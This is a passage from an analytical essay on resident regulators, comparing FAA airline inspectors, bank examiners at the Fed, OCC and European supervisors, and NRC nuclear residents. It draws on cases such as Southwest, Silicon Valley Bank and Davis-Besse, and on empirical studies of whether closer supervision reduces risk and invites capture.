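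Outside review costs less than rotation and keeps good inspectors where they are. But outsiders had already reviewed the Southwest office several times, and the region had done little with their findings. A fixed term doesn't depend on a manager's willingness to act. Gawadzinski was supervising Boutris by 2003, so a three-year limit would have moved him before the missed checks came to light, though a five-year limit might not have. FlightGlobal reported that a House bill would have set a five-year limit for principal supervisory inspectors.

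The panel also thought the FAA's regional managers had misread the quarrel in the Southwest office as a clash of personalities, when the two camps disagreed about whether to punish airlines or work with them. The panel heard of another office where a single inspector started most of the enforcement actions against a major airline. Airline officials often called such people "rogue inspectors", but several of them struck the panel as articulate and professional. The panel advised the FAA to look for offices where one inspector started a disproportionate share of enforcement actions. The disagreement helps explain why the Southwest office was so dysfunctional, but not why Gawadzinski accepted a report that he knew to be false.

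Stimpson and colleagues also questioned whether so many inspectors should each work on only one airline. In most regulatory agencies, an inspector deals with several companies. FAA teams for different airlines can interpret the same rule differently, so aircraft waiting in the same queue may be following different de-icing requirements. Three teams may also inspect the same repair shop, each under a different airline's manual. The panel suggested that local teams able to inspect any aircraft at an airport might reduce both the inconsistency and the risk of capture, but it did not recommend them.

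### Southwest again

Ten years later, the same FAA office was again letting Southwest fly while the airline broke the rules. DOT OIG's *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines’ Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020) describes problems with second-hand aircraft and with the weight of loaded aircraft.

Pilots need to know their aircraft's weight and how it is distributed, because both affect take-off and landing. At Southwest, workers counted bags by hand and a gate agent typed in the totals. In January 2018 the FAA learned that the figures were often wrong. The airline agreed to audit a quarter of its daily flights and investigate any error above 300 pounds. Between March 2018 and July 2019 there were more than 4,000 errors of at least that size, and the largest was nearly 7,000 pounds.

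Southwest's analysis found no safety effect from errors below 1,500 pounds. The FAA didn't accept that figure as the definition of accurate data but used it as the threshold for reporting violations. The FAA's principal inspector then accepted repeated self-disclosures while the errors continued and let the airline put several events into one report. The inspector explained that the airline had shown the risk to be low and that handling the reports this way saved the office administrative work. The FAA closed its investigation without enforcement, although the principal inspector didn't believe that Southwest had found the real cause.

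The second problem concerned 88 used aircraft, most of them from foreign airlines, that Southwest added to its fleet between 2014 and 2018. Before such an aircraft enters service, the FAA or a designee (a private person authorised by the FAA) must confirm that it meets US standards. This normally takes three to four weeks, but designees approved 71 of the 88 on the day Southwest submitted them, relying on the airline's summaries instead of reading the full records. In 2017 FAA inspectors began finding undocumented major repairs. Southwest made more than 150,000 flights with aircraft that were later found to have deficiencies. The FAA let the airline keep using these aircraft because the agency accepted Southwest's view that the risk was low.

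The safeguards from 2008 did little to prevent this. The second signature was meant to stop an inspector from hiding a bad decision from the office manager, as Gawadzinski had, but it does little when the manager makes the same mistake. This time local staff kept senior FAA managers informed about the weight errors, and managers defended the decision to leave it to the airline to find the cause.

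I wouldn't call the 2018 case simple capture.

Inspectors knew about the violations, so their inaction was partly a failure of will. But they also had no guidance on judging risk assessments, which made it hard to challenge Southwest's analysis. The airline may have been right that small errors in weight were harmless. But under FAA rules, an airline's own safety system can't substitute for compliance, and only the FAA can grant an exemption, after finding that the exemption would provide equivalent safety.

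The FAA agreed with all 11 of the auditors' recommendations. ch-aviation quotes the agency as admitting that the office hadn't followed guidance on the 88 aircraft and, at times, on the weight data. Southwest told Fox News that it "adamantly" disagreed with what the auditors wrote about its safety culture.

More seriously, whistleblowers alleged that FAA officials had knowingly permitted unsafe practices at Southwest with few or no repercussions. The Office of Special Counsel summarised their allegations in a letter to the President. The FAA reported that it couldn't substantiate a claim that Southwest had pressed mechanics to sign off unfinished work, because it had no specific incidents to investigate.

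### When inspectors can't find out

Many oversight failures do not stem from friendship between inspectors and airlines. In 2005 DOT OIG found that inspectors at five large airlines had not completed 26% of their planned inspections, and more than half of the missed ones were in areas where inspectors had already identified risks. At United the figure was 42%. Inspectors told the independent panel in 2008 that they spent 70 to 80% of their day at a computer. Some said they could only finish the FAA's questionnaires in reasonable time by answering "yes" to most of the questions, since a "no" required a written explanation.

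The February 2026 audit of oversight at United found similar weaknesses. Fortune reports that inspectors said their front-line managers had ordered virtual inspections, against FAA policy. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026) adds that the travel budget was too small, and that the FAA still hadn't carried out every recommendation made since 2019 on reviewing airlines' safety systems and data.

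United's inspectors lacked colleagues, travel money and records. None of this shows that they were too fond of the airline, but an airline with a weak maintenance programme benefits in much the same way whether its inspectors are lenient or absent. Boutris found the cracked aircraft at Midway because he was in the hangar at night, and he might well have missed it on a video call.

Rotation would not relieve these shortages and could make them worse. Given the poor handovers at the SkyWest office, the FAA would probably lose more knowledge if it moved all its principal inspectors every few years.

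The FAA put more inspectors on Boeing's factory floor after a panel called a door plug blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024. Investigators found that factory workers had removed the plug and refitted it without its bolts, and that Boeing had no record of the job. Inspectors on the floor might see unrecorded work like this, which they couldn't find by checking only paperwork.

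## How do permanent examiners work in banks and nuclear plants?

Resident nuclear inspectors and bank examiners both stay with one institution for years, but their daily work is very different. Every day, nuclear inspectors can see work that leaves no record, as inspectors on Boeing's factory floor can. Bank examiners rarely need to, because nearly everything a bank does leaves a record, but they have far more records than they can read.

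### The teams at the largest banks

Many of the largest American banks, including JPMorgan Chase, have two resident teams, one from the OCC and one from the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. The OCC oversees the national bank, which takes deposits and makes loans. The Fed oversees the holding company, which owns the national bank and may also own a stockbroker or other businesses. The law requires the Fed to rely on the OCC's examinations as far as it can.

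The OCC organises its examiners by bank size. Since October 2025 it has had one group for banks with more than $500 billion in assets or a foreign parent, another for those with $30 billion to $500 billion, and a third for community banks, according to Orrick's *OCC announces forthcoming changes to its organizational structure* (2025). The head of each group reports directly to the Comptroller, who runs the agency.

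The Fed's supervisors work for its regional Reserve Banks, under authority delegated by the Board of Governors in Washington. In *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2015) described how the New York Fed, where they worked as economists, supervised companies such as Citigroup and Goldman Sachs in 2014. They interviewed the supervisors and analysed internal records of how staff spent their hours. They didn't try to judge whether the system worked, and some of what they described has since changed.

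Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2017) report that the teams for the largest companies had between 8 and 21 people, with an average of 12. Each company also had about nine specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or computer failures, bringing the average total to about 21 people. JPMorgan Chase had more than 200,000 employees at the time. Companies outside this top group got much less attention. The New York Fed had 32 supervisors for about 25 other large foreign banks, some of whom covered several banks each.

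A senior supervisory officer led each team and dealt with the company's chief executive and board. A deputy ran the team day to day. Financial analysts followed the company's profits, its capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) and its liquidity (the cash it can raise quickly), and they talked mostly to the chief financial officer. Each of the other members followed a line of business or a central function such as pay. Nearly every senior manager therefore had a regular counterpart on the team. This arrangement helps examiners gather information, but it also gives them and the managers plenty of time to develop a shared outlook.

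Before 2011, the New York Fed's risk specialists moved from bank to bank, helping each team with one project at a time. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed assigned many of them to one company each. The share who spent at least two-thirds of their time on one company rose from under 5% to over 30%. It also wanted more comparison between companies, so supervisors from different teams who shared a speciality generally met every week.

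Team members had to move to another company after five years, though the Fed could extend a leader's term in special circumstances. Since 2000, leaders had stayed an average of only 2.3 years. The FAA rejected rotation as too expensive. Rotation was easier for the New York Fed because most of the companies had offices in or near the same city. But a leader who stays 2.3 years sees only about two annual cycles before a successor has to start learning the company.

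The teams used to have their own offices inside the companies. By 2014 the New York Fed was moving them out, because the teams could read the companies' internal systems remotely and it wanted them to share information and stay independent. The teams spent about 55% of their hours on site that year, compared with about 90% over the previous decade. The OCC, which often supervises the same companies, tried moving its examiners out too but gave up the effort in 2017.

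### A year of supervision

At the start of the year, the team of examiners assigned to a bank lists the main risks the bank faces, such as its loans on office buildings, and writes a supervision plan, which it doesn't show to the bank. The plan sets out what the team will watch all year, what it will examine closely and how much time it will give to reviews that cover several banks. In 2014, about half of a New York Fed team's work also involved companies other than the one it was assigned to. A committee of senior Fed officials set the final priorities and went over the plan with the team twice a year.

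Most of the work is continuous monitoring, which means reading the bank's internal reports and meeting its managers. Eisenbach and colleagues found that supervisors received daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports and could ask for any other report the bank produced. Nobody could read every report closely, so supervisors looked for changes. In the office-loan example, an analyst might notice that the bank had begun lending a larger share of each building's value. Supervisors were particularly interested in reports to the board, which show what the directors knew when they made a decision.

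In meetings, supervisors asked questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They often asked several people the same question, because conflicting answers can reveal a problem. An auditor who checks documents against a list would probably not learn that the head of lending and the head of risk understood the bank's limit on office loans differently.

When something looks wrong, the team can take a closer look in two ways. In what the Fed calls enhanced continuous monitoring, supervisors hold extra meetings, ask for special data and test a few transactions. A formal examination may involve the same activities but follows a fixed procedure. Supervisors send the bank a letter announcing the examination and requesting information, write a memo on its scope, record their conclusions, present the results at a closing meeting and issue a report. Teams often preferred enhanced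 monitoring because it was faster, but formal examinations had the advantage that managers had to set aside staff for them.

A horizontal examination can show whether other banks are taking the same risk on office buildings. The Fed also runs some large reviews every year. Under the 2014 system, its annual review of capital planning covered 31 companies, and it could restrict a company's dividends if it objected to the plan.

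If the team finds a weakness, it usually sends the bank's directors a matter requiring attention (MRA), a written finding that describes the problem and sets a deadline for fixing it. A more urgent version is a matter requiring immediate attention (MRIA). Neither is a penalty, and the Fed's authority to issue them rests on supervisory practice rather than an explicit legal power. Banks generally comply because the Fed can escalate. It can negotiate a confidential agreement that places restrictions on the bank until the problem is fixed, or go further and issue a legally binding order, fine the bank or limit its growth.

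In the example, the bank might respond by setting a firm limit on office loans and giving its risk department power to refuse new ones. Supervisors would then check that it had done so and that the change was likely to last. The whole process could take a long time. MRAs that the New York Fed issued to its largest companies from 2011 on and closed by late 2014 stayed open for an average of 1.4 years. Another 660 were still open then, at an average age of 1.7 years. Large banks normally had many findings open at once, so a new one didn't necessarily alarm their managers.

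The team also rates the company, usually once a year. In 2014 the Fed rated holding companies from 1 (best) to 5 on their risk management, their financial condition and the danger their other businesses posed to the bank. It has since given the largest companies separate ratings for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. The OCC rates the bank itself under a system called CAMELS, for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating can stop a company from buying a rival or opening branches.

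The resident team proposes a rating but doesn't make the final decision. In the system Eisenbach and colleagues describe, other New York Fed staff reviewed the proposal, and then a committee from across the Fed considered all the largest companies together. A team that had grown too fond of its bank would have had to defend a generous rating to people who had never met the managers. In 2007, the principal inspector at Southwest could accept and close the airline's disclosure without any such outside review.

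### Why bank findings are secret

Ratings, examination reports and most written findings are confidential supervisory information, which the regulator owns and even the bank can't publish without permission. Legally binding orders and fines are mostly public, but they are rare. The New York Fed took about 1,540 supervisory actions against the largest companies it supervised between January 2011 and November 2014, and only about 20 were formal actions of that kind.

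People are more candid with examiners when what they say is kept secret. A bank manager who admits that nobody has checked the value of the office buildings wants help with the problem, or at least lenient treatment, and doesn't want to read about it in the newspaper. Banks have an extra reason for caution, because depositors who hear of a bad rating may all withdraw their money at once and cause the failure the examiners were trying to prevent. The Freedom of Information Act exempts bank examination reports as a class, but airlines' safety management records have no such protection.

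Because of confidentiality, outsiders can't tell whether supervisors are doing their job. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, acknowledges that the public often has little information about supervision because so much of it is confidential. Investors may buy shares in a bank without knowing that examiners have criticised it for years. Confidentiality also protects captured examiners, since nobody outside the agency can see which findings they chose not to write. The Fed published its examiners' findings on Silicon Valley Bank only after depositors had fled and the bank had failed in March 2023.

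Keeping the secrets safe is also hard. In 2025 the OCC disclosed that intruders had read its officials' emails, including some with sensitive information about banks. In July 2026 the bank regulators announced new limits on sending and storing their most sensitive material (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). They will sometimes review it at the bank instead, and they will tell a bank within 72 hours if someone has compromised its data.

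The New York Fed moved its examiners out of the banks because remote access had improved, but the risk of leaks is now a reason for them to do some tasks on site. An AI company could likewise argue that examiners should access its model weights on site, because anyone who stole a copy of these files would have the trained model.

### Britain and the euro area

British bank supervisors spend less time on site. The Prudential Regulation Authority assigns teams to the largest banks, but the teams work from the regulator's offices, read the banks' data and visit for meetings and reviews. Each year the supervisors agree among themselves on the main risks at a bank and write to its board about what it should do. When they need more detail, they can require the bank to pay for a report by an outside expert, often an accounting firm. This lets a small team investigate a technical subject without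 hiring specialists. But the outside firm may want other work from the same bank, so the supervisors have to approve the bank's choice of expert or choose one themselves.

The European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the largest banks in the euro area directly since 2014. Each bank has a joint supervisory team made up of ECB staff and supervisors from the countries where the bank operates. The ECB official who coordinates the team generally comes from a different country than the bank, which makes it harder for a government to protect a national champion. National supervisors still contribute knowledge of local law and language.

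The ECB also separates monitoring from inspection. The joint team monitors the bank all year, mostly from its own offices. When the ECB wants a thorough look at something such as the bank's loan files, it sends an inspection team, which may include members of the joint team but has a different leader. The inspectors therefore have no old decisions of their own to defend, though they have to learn the bank quickly. This resembles the outside reviews that the independent panel proposed for long-standing FAA offices, but the ECB does it routinely.

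### What changed for American bank examiners in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration's appointees think examiners had become preoccupied with paperwork. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, wants them to concentrate on risks that could seriously damage a bank's finances. The Fed instructed its staff to do so in October 2025, and the current version of those instructions dates from April 2026.

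*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) lets supervisors issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) on safety grounds only if a weakness has significantly harmed the bank's finances or would create "a significant probability of significant harm" if left alone. For anything less, they can make an observation, which the bank may ignore. Supervisors will also normally make only an observation if the bank finds a serious weakness itself and promptly starts to fix it. Like the FAA's disclosure programme, this rewards honesty but depends on someone checking the repair.

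The Fed has cut back that checking. Supervisors used to ask whether a fix would last before they closed a finding. They must now close it as soon as the bank has fixed the problem, and issue a new finding if the fix later fails. They should also normally rely on the bank's internal auditors to confirm the fix. The October version of the *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025) let them do so whenever the audit department had a satisfactory rating. The April version adds a useful safeguard, that supervisors should first assess the auditors' work. Even so, the resident team now depends more on what the bank's employees tell it.

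The April principles also end horizontal reviews of large banks unless a senior official decides that the benefits of a particular review outweigh its costs. This removes one of the main remedies for having examiners who each know only one bank. Another provision encourages banks to tell senior officials when examiners break the principles. Banks should be able to complain about an unreasonable examiner, but airlines used complaints to get strict FAA inspectors removed. Bank examiners may now hesitate to write findings that a bank will dispute.

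Governor Michael Barr, who held Bowman's post before her, cautioned against narrowing oversight, according to Orrick's *Fed issues new supervisory principles as Fed Governor Barr cautions against narrowing* (2025). Bowman answered in the Federal Reserve's announcement (2025) that the Fed was "sharpening" its focus. She has a point, because a bank with dozens of open findings may spend as much effort on trivial ones as on dangerous ones. But weak procedures often come before losses, and examiners usually can't prove how likely the losses are. In the office loan example, the lack of a firm limit might look like a paperwork problem until property prices fell.

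The OCC has moved in the same direction. In February 2026 Comptroller Jonathan Gould told bank chief executives that the agency would review its outstanding MRAs, as Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026) reports. In August the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) finalised standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and limit how far back they can look, according to Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*.

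Then, in September, Gould said he was limiting how many days examiners can spend at the banks they oversee (Sanneh (2026), in *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). The effect on the resident teams is uncertain. In June, Gould had told Congress about limits on the working days an examination may take, listing them among measures to help community banks (Gould (2026), in *Statement of Jonathan V. Gould*). A cap on days would make little sense for examiners who work full time at one large bank, unless the OCC meant to end that arrangement.

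Both agencies are also shrinking. Bowman planned to cut the Fed's supervision and regulation division from nearly 500 authorised posts to about 350 by the end of 2026, mainly through departures and voluntary exits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). The Fed as a whole had about 4,500 supervisory staff in 2015, by Lucca and Townsend's count. The division works for the Board in Washington, while the resident teams belong to the Reserve Banks, so the cut affects the people who set policy and check the teams' work more than the teams themselves.

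The OCC's staff cuts could directly affect its resident examiners. Risk.net's *How staff exodus could leave the OCC high and dry* reports that the agency planned to lose almost a third of its staff and that some teams were losing well over two-thirds. In June 2026 the OCC offered another round of buyouts (Bloomberg Law, *OCC Preparing for New Round of Job Cuts as Top Officials Depart*). Buyouts are a poor way to shrink a resident team because experienced employees, who know the bank best and can most easily find other work, are often the ones who accept.

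### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC approved its resident inspector programme in 1977. Until then, inspectors had travelled from regional offices and mostly saw what a plant was doing on the days they visited. The agency was still introducing residents in March 1979, when a stuck valve and a series of operator mistakes caused part of a reactor core to melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators had misread conditions inside the reactor and reduced the flow of cooling water. After the accident, the NRC expanded the programme.

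NRC regulations require the plant's owner to give the residents free office space. The owner must also give them immediate access to the plant, on the same terms as regular employees, once they have identified themselves and met the security and radiation rules. Employees may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to, so a resident can walk into the control room at three in the morning and see how the night shift behaves when it isn't expecting anyone.

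Resident inspectors at a nuclear plant typically start the day in the control room, where they read the operators' logs, check the instruments and ask about anything that changed overnight. They often sit in on the managers' morning meeting, and they review the plant's own list of newly reported problems, such as a leaking pump or a skipped step in a procedure. Then they choose what to inspect. If a backup diesel generator is due for a test, one of them may watch mechanics prepare it, see whether it starts in time, and later check that the written record matches what happened.

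This is close to the FAA's division between design and performance assessments, but nuclear residents can observe performance almost whenever they like. Specialists from the regional office inspect subjects such as radiation protection, fire safety and security, and the residents tell them what to look for. Each site has two residents, one senior to the other, who serve there for up to seven years and can check each other's judgment.

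Nuclear inspection findings are mostly public, unlike those of bank examiners. The NRC grades the more important ones by colour, from green (very low safety significance) through white and yellow to red, and does more inspections at plants with worse grades. It posts inspection reports on its website, including the resident inspectors' quarterly findings, but withholds most details about security. This weakens the argument that supervision has to be secret to work. However, publishing a plant's problems can't cause a run, as it can at a bank. Resident inspectors can also see a leaking pump even if managers aren't candid, so publicity hampers them less than it would an examiner who relies on what people say.

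The resident inspector programme may soon change. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reorganise, reduce staff in some areas and revise its reactor oversight process to cut what the order called unnecessary burdens. Residents carry out much of the standard inspection work, so if the NRC requires fewer inspections, it will be harder to justify two full-time inspectors at every site, even though much of their value comes from noticing things outside the inspection plan.

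### Who pays and who is in charge

The companies pay for most of this oversight. The OCC charges national banks a fee twice a year, based mainly on their assets, and doesn't need a budget from Congress. The Fed gets its money from its own investments, though the law also requires it to charge the largest companies for the cost of supervising them. The NRC has to recover nearly all of its budget from the industry. It charges each reactor an annual fee and bills the plant by the hour for inspection work, including the residents' time, but Congress still decides how much the agency may spend. By contrast, the FAA's money comes from general taxes and from taxes on tickets and fuel.

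An agency funded by industry fees doesn't rely on taxpayers' willingness to pay for inspectors, but it can come to depend on the industry. A national bank that dislikes the OCC can convert to a state charter and stop paying it fees, which gives the OCC a reason to keep its banks content, whereas a nuclear plant cannot switch regulators.

Resident examiners at banks and nuclear plants report to their regulator, not to the company. An OCC examiner in charge answers to the head of the large-bank group and, through that official, to the Comptroller, whom the President appoints. The Fed's team leaders answer to their Reserve Bank, whose work the Board in Washington supervises. Nuclear residents report to a manager in one of the NRC's regional offices, who answers to the agency's headquarters and ultimately to its five commissioners. The company can complain to any of these officials, but it can't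 choose its inspectors, negotiate their hourly rate or remove them.

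## What does the evidence say about permanent examiners?

Economists have fairly good evidence that banks take fewer risks when examiners give them more attention, but they have hardly studied whether stationing those examiners inside the bank helps. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) calls even the effectiveness of bank supervision "hotly debated" and lists two old complaints, that examiners fail to see risks and that they put off dealing with failing banks.

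### Does closer attention make a bank safer?

Examiners spend most of their time where they expect trouble, which makes their effect hard to measure. At the Fed, companies with poor ratings receive two to three times as many supervisory hours as those with good ones. A researcher who compared closely examined banks with the rest might wrongly conclude that examiners make banks riskier.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, got round this problem by using the Fed's district borders. The twelve districts still have the borders set under a 1913 law, and the staff in each district concentrate on its biggest companies. At the end of 2014, the largest bank holding company in the St Louis district had $26 billion in assets, and the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. A company with $20 billion would therefore get a lot of attention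 in St Louis and much less in New York, for reasons unrelated to how risky it is.

The economists checked this against confidential records of how Fed supervisors spent their hours from 2006 to 2014. The five or so largest companies in each district received more than twice the hours expected from their size, complexity, performance and ratings. The economists then matched these companies with similar ones that weren't among the largest in their own districts. The more closely supervised companies had 15 to 25% lower rates of bad loans and steadier earnings, and the difference in risk was greatest in downturns. The economists estimate that 20% more supervisory hours goes with a 9 to 10% drop in earnings volatility, which protects a bank about as well as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. The closely supervised companies were no less profitable and didn't grow significantly more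 slowly.

The study, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2020, makes a careful comparison, but being the biggest bank in a small district could itself make a company safer, for instance because it faces weaker competition and has more to lose. Hirtle and colleagues matched companies on market share and tried several other checks, but they accept that they can't rule such explanations out. They also can't tell which of the supervisors' activities helped. The sample excludes the very largest banks, which have the big resident teams, because no other banks are big enough to match them with.

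*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) offers stronger evidence of cause and effect by studying a supervisor's office move. In 1983 the agency that supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Thrifts took deposits and made mostly home loans. According to the paper, 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned instead of moving, leaving two field supervisors to cover almost 500 thrifts. The main official reason for the move was that Dallas was easier to reach, and the move was unrelated to the condition of the thrifts. Thrifts elsewhere followed the same rules and kept their supervisors, so Kandrac and Schlusche could treat the move as a natural experiment.

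By the end of 1985, thrifts in the district had raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by about 7 percentage points more than thrifts elsewhere. The district's thrifts also grew 15 to 21% faster and used accounting devices to make their capital look healthier. Kandrac and Schlusche attribute roughly 24 additional failures to the loss of supervisors. Those failures cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion.

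The local economy, including the oil and property boom in Texas at the time, is unlikely to explain these results. The economists found the same pattern when they compared thrifts in Arkansas, where oil mattered little, with those in neighbouring Missouri. Commercial banks in the same district, which had other supervisors, showed no such change. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), the published version, keeps the causal claim, which seems justified. But the case was extreme, because supervision almost vanished just after Congress had allowed thrifts into kinds of lending they didn't understand. Nobody can infer from it what a team of twelve examiners would gain from three more.

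In the Dallas case, the extra risk-taking stopped in 1986, when other districts sent 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week effort. They had no inside knowledge of the thrifts. The economists suggest that familiarity might have helped them do even better, but a large enough group of outsiders was able to stop the extra risk-taking without it.

### Does it matter where the examiners are?

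Two studies of closed field offices address more directly whether it matters where examiners are based. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) studied banks whose local OCC office had closed, leaving a more distant office to supervise them. They located the offices using 30 years of internal telephone directories. According to their 2017 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?*, the affected banks increased their dividends by 10% more than other banks in the same metropolitan area, and their ratio of capital to assets fell by 3.7% more. They also failed more often two to three years later. The effects were stronger where the closure had lengthened the drive between bank and examiner.

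*The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, by Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, studies office closures by three federal agencies between 2002 and 2013, comparing banks in the same county that answered to different offices. Banks that lost their nearby office increased their lending by 6 to 10%, mainly in riskier kinds of loan. They were also slower to set money aside for losses and more likely to fail in the 2008–09 crisis. Their returns fell relative to the risks they took, which suggests that the local examiners had been giving useful advice.

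The agencies generally closed small offices when the workload of a larger office nearby had fallen, not because the affected banks were in trouble, so it is reasonable to read the results as causal. The results also count against the strongest fears about capture. If examiners mostly become soft on banks they work near, the banks should have behaved more cautiously after the examiners moved away, but they behaved less cautiously.

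However, Lim and colleagues studied community banks, partly because examiners travel to these banks and have no desks there. Their study therefore compares visiting examiners who travel different distances, not visiting examiners with resident ones. None of these studies compares an examiner based inside a bank with an equally skilled one who spends the same hours on it from outside. The New York Fed moved its examiners out of the banks before 2014, but this is a poor test of the difference because the move affected only a few very large companies and the Fed was changing its teams and methods at the same time.

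### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that insurance didn't cover 94% of the bank's deposits, most of which belonged to technology companies backed by venture capital. These customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble, and they did so in March 2023, when the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on sales of securities.

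By 2022, Silicon Valley Bank was one of the biggest holding companies in the San Francisco Fed's district, the kind that usually gets extra supervisory hours. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. In its own review in April, the Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that supervisors hadn't fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and hadn't done enough to make it quickly fix the weaknesses they did find.

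Michelle Bowman later hired a consulting firm, Starling, to look again. In September 2026 she presented its initial findings, saying that staff knew, or should have known, about the vulnerabilities as early as March 2022. Examiners believed that doing nothing was safer for them personally than acting and being wrong, and it wasn't clear who had the authority to decide.

In October, Bowman said that the bank had received 54 matters requiring attention or immediate attention since 2019 and that none required it to deal with its core financial risks. According to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says*, she explained that supervisors had often concentrated on processes, governance and controls. Some of the findings concerned the bank's plans for a cash shortage, but a bank can satisfy a demand for a better plan without holding more cash.

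The 2023 and 2026 reviews disagree about why supervisors were slow. The 2023 review partly blamed the Fed's response to a 2018 law that eased rules for banks of this size, along with pressure from senior officials for a gentler style of supervision. Starling's 2026 review rejected the law as a cause and cleared Randal Quarles, the Fed's vice chair for supervision until October 2021. A June letter to Bowman, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), objects that the Fed's own 2023 review had confirmed that Quarles's effort to change the culture of supervision had an effect.

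Neither review is a neutral source. Fed staff wrote the first, and the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes it as rushed and limited in scope. Bowman commissioned the second, and its conclusions suit her case for lighter rules. The Fed didn't release the full report when she announced the conclusions. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary findings as an assessment of three earlier government reviews, so they may rest on little new evidence.

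Still, both reviews found that supervisors knew of serious weaknesses and acted too slowly. In both accounts, they hesitated because of pressures inside the Fed, not because of favours from the bank. More time in the bank's offices would probably have given them more to write about the same weaknesses, but it wouldn't have settled who could order the bank to change.

### The corroded reactor at Davis-Besse

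Inspectors did have desks on the premises at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers repairing a nozzle on the reactor's lid found a hole about the size of a football in the steel. Cooling water containing boric acid had been leaking through a crack and eating away the lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was still holding back the highly pressurized water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started losing its coolant.

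The NRC's resident inspectors had worked at the plant throughout. Heat and radiation kept them away from the lid while the reactor was running, but there were signs of trouble elsewhere. Rust-coloured particles clogged the filters of radiation monitors, and boric acid built up on the air coolers. During a shutdown in 2000, plant staff photographed reddish deposits running down from the lid. GAO and the NRC's reviewers later found that inspectors had known about some of these signs without recognising how serious they were.

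The residents were generalists, and corrosion by boric acid is a specialist subject. Being at the plant gave them clues, such as a dirty filter, but somebody also had to link those clues to a hole in the lid. The owner's employees made that harder by knowingly making false statements to the NRC about the condition of the reactor, as the owner later admitted.

Officials at NRC headquarters also had a chance to find the hole sooner. In late 2001 they were worried about cracked nozzles at plants of this type and drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down for an inspection by the end of the year, but they then let the plant run until February. The agency's inspector general concluded that they did so in large part to spare the owner the cost, though the NRC's chairman disputed that conclusion. If the inspector general was right, the officials who showed the most concern for the company's finances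 worked in Maryland, hundreds of miles from the plant.

### How good is the evidence of capture?

Much of the best-known evidence comes from the New York Fed. After the 2008 crisis, its president asked David Beim, a former banker who taught at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) drew on interviews with staff. The Federal Reserve listed the report's lessons in its 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank because they applied to that case too. According to the list, supervisors were too deferential and too afraid of risk themselves, particularly while banks were making money. They had shifted towards reviewing banks' risk processes instead of the risks themselves, and seeking consensus had delayed them and led them to smooth over difficult issues.

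Fourteen years before Silicon Valley Bank failed, Beim's report gave the Fed a fair description of what would go wrong there. It is good evidence of how deference works, since the people Beim interviewed were describing their own office. But interviews at one Reserve Bank can't establish how common the problem is, or whether examiners outside the banks would have been bolder.

The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, in 2011, when it was recruiting specialists to address weaknesses like those Beim had found, and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and by her account her superiors pressed her to change the finding. She refused, and the New York Fed fired her in May 2012, after seven months.

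Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. In 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts. In one, a senior supervisor called a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". His team raised it with Goldman only gently, and afterwards a team member worried that criticism would discourage the company from disclosing such deals in future. The FAA treats airlines leniently for much the same reason.

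The New York Fed said it fired Segarra over her performance, not her findings. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, without deciding which side was right. The extracts come from one team and from an examiner in dispute with it, so they can't support a general claim about resident examiners. But unlike most evidence of capture, they preserve what examiners said at the time, before anyone knew it would matter.

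In its 2019 review of large bank supervision at the OCC, GAO examined the agency's defences against regulatory capture and recommended improving them. The review offers limited evidence because GAO didn't try to measure how often examiners had gone easy on a bank.

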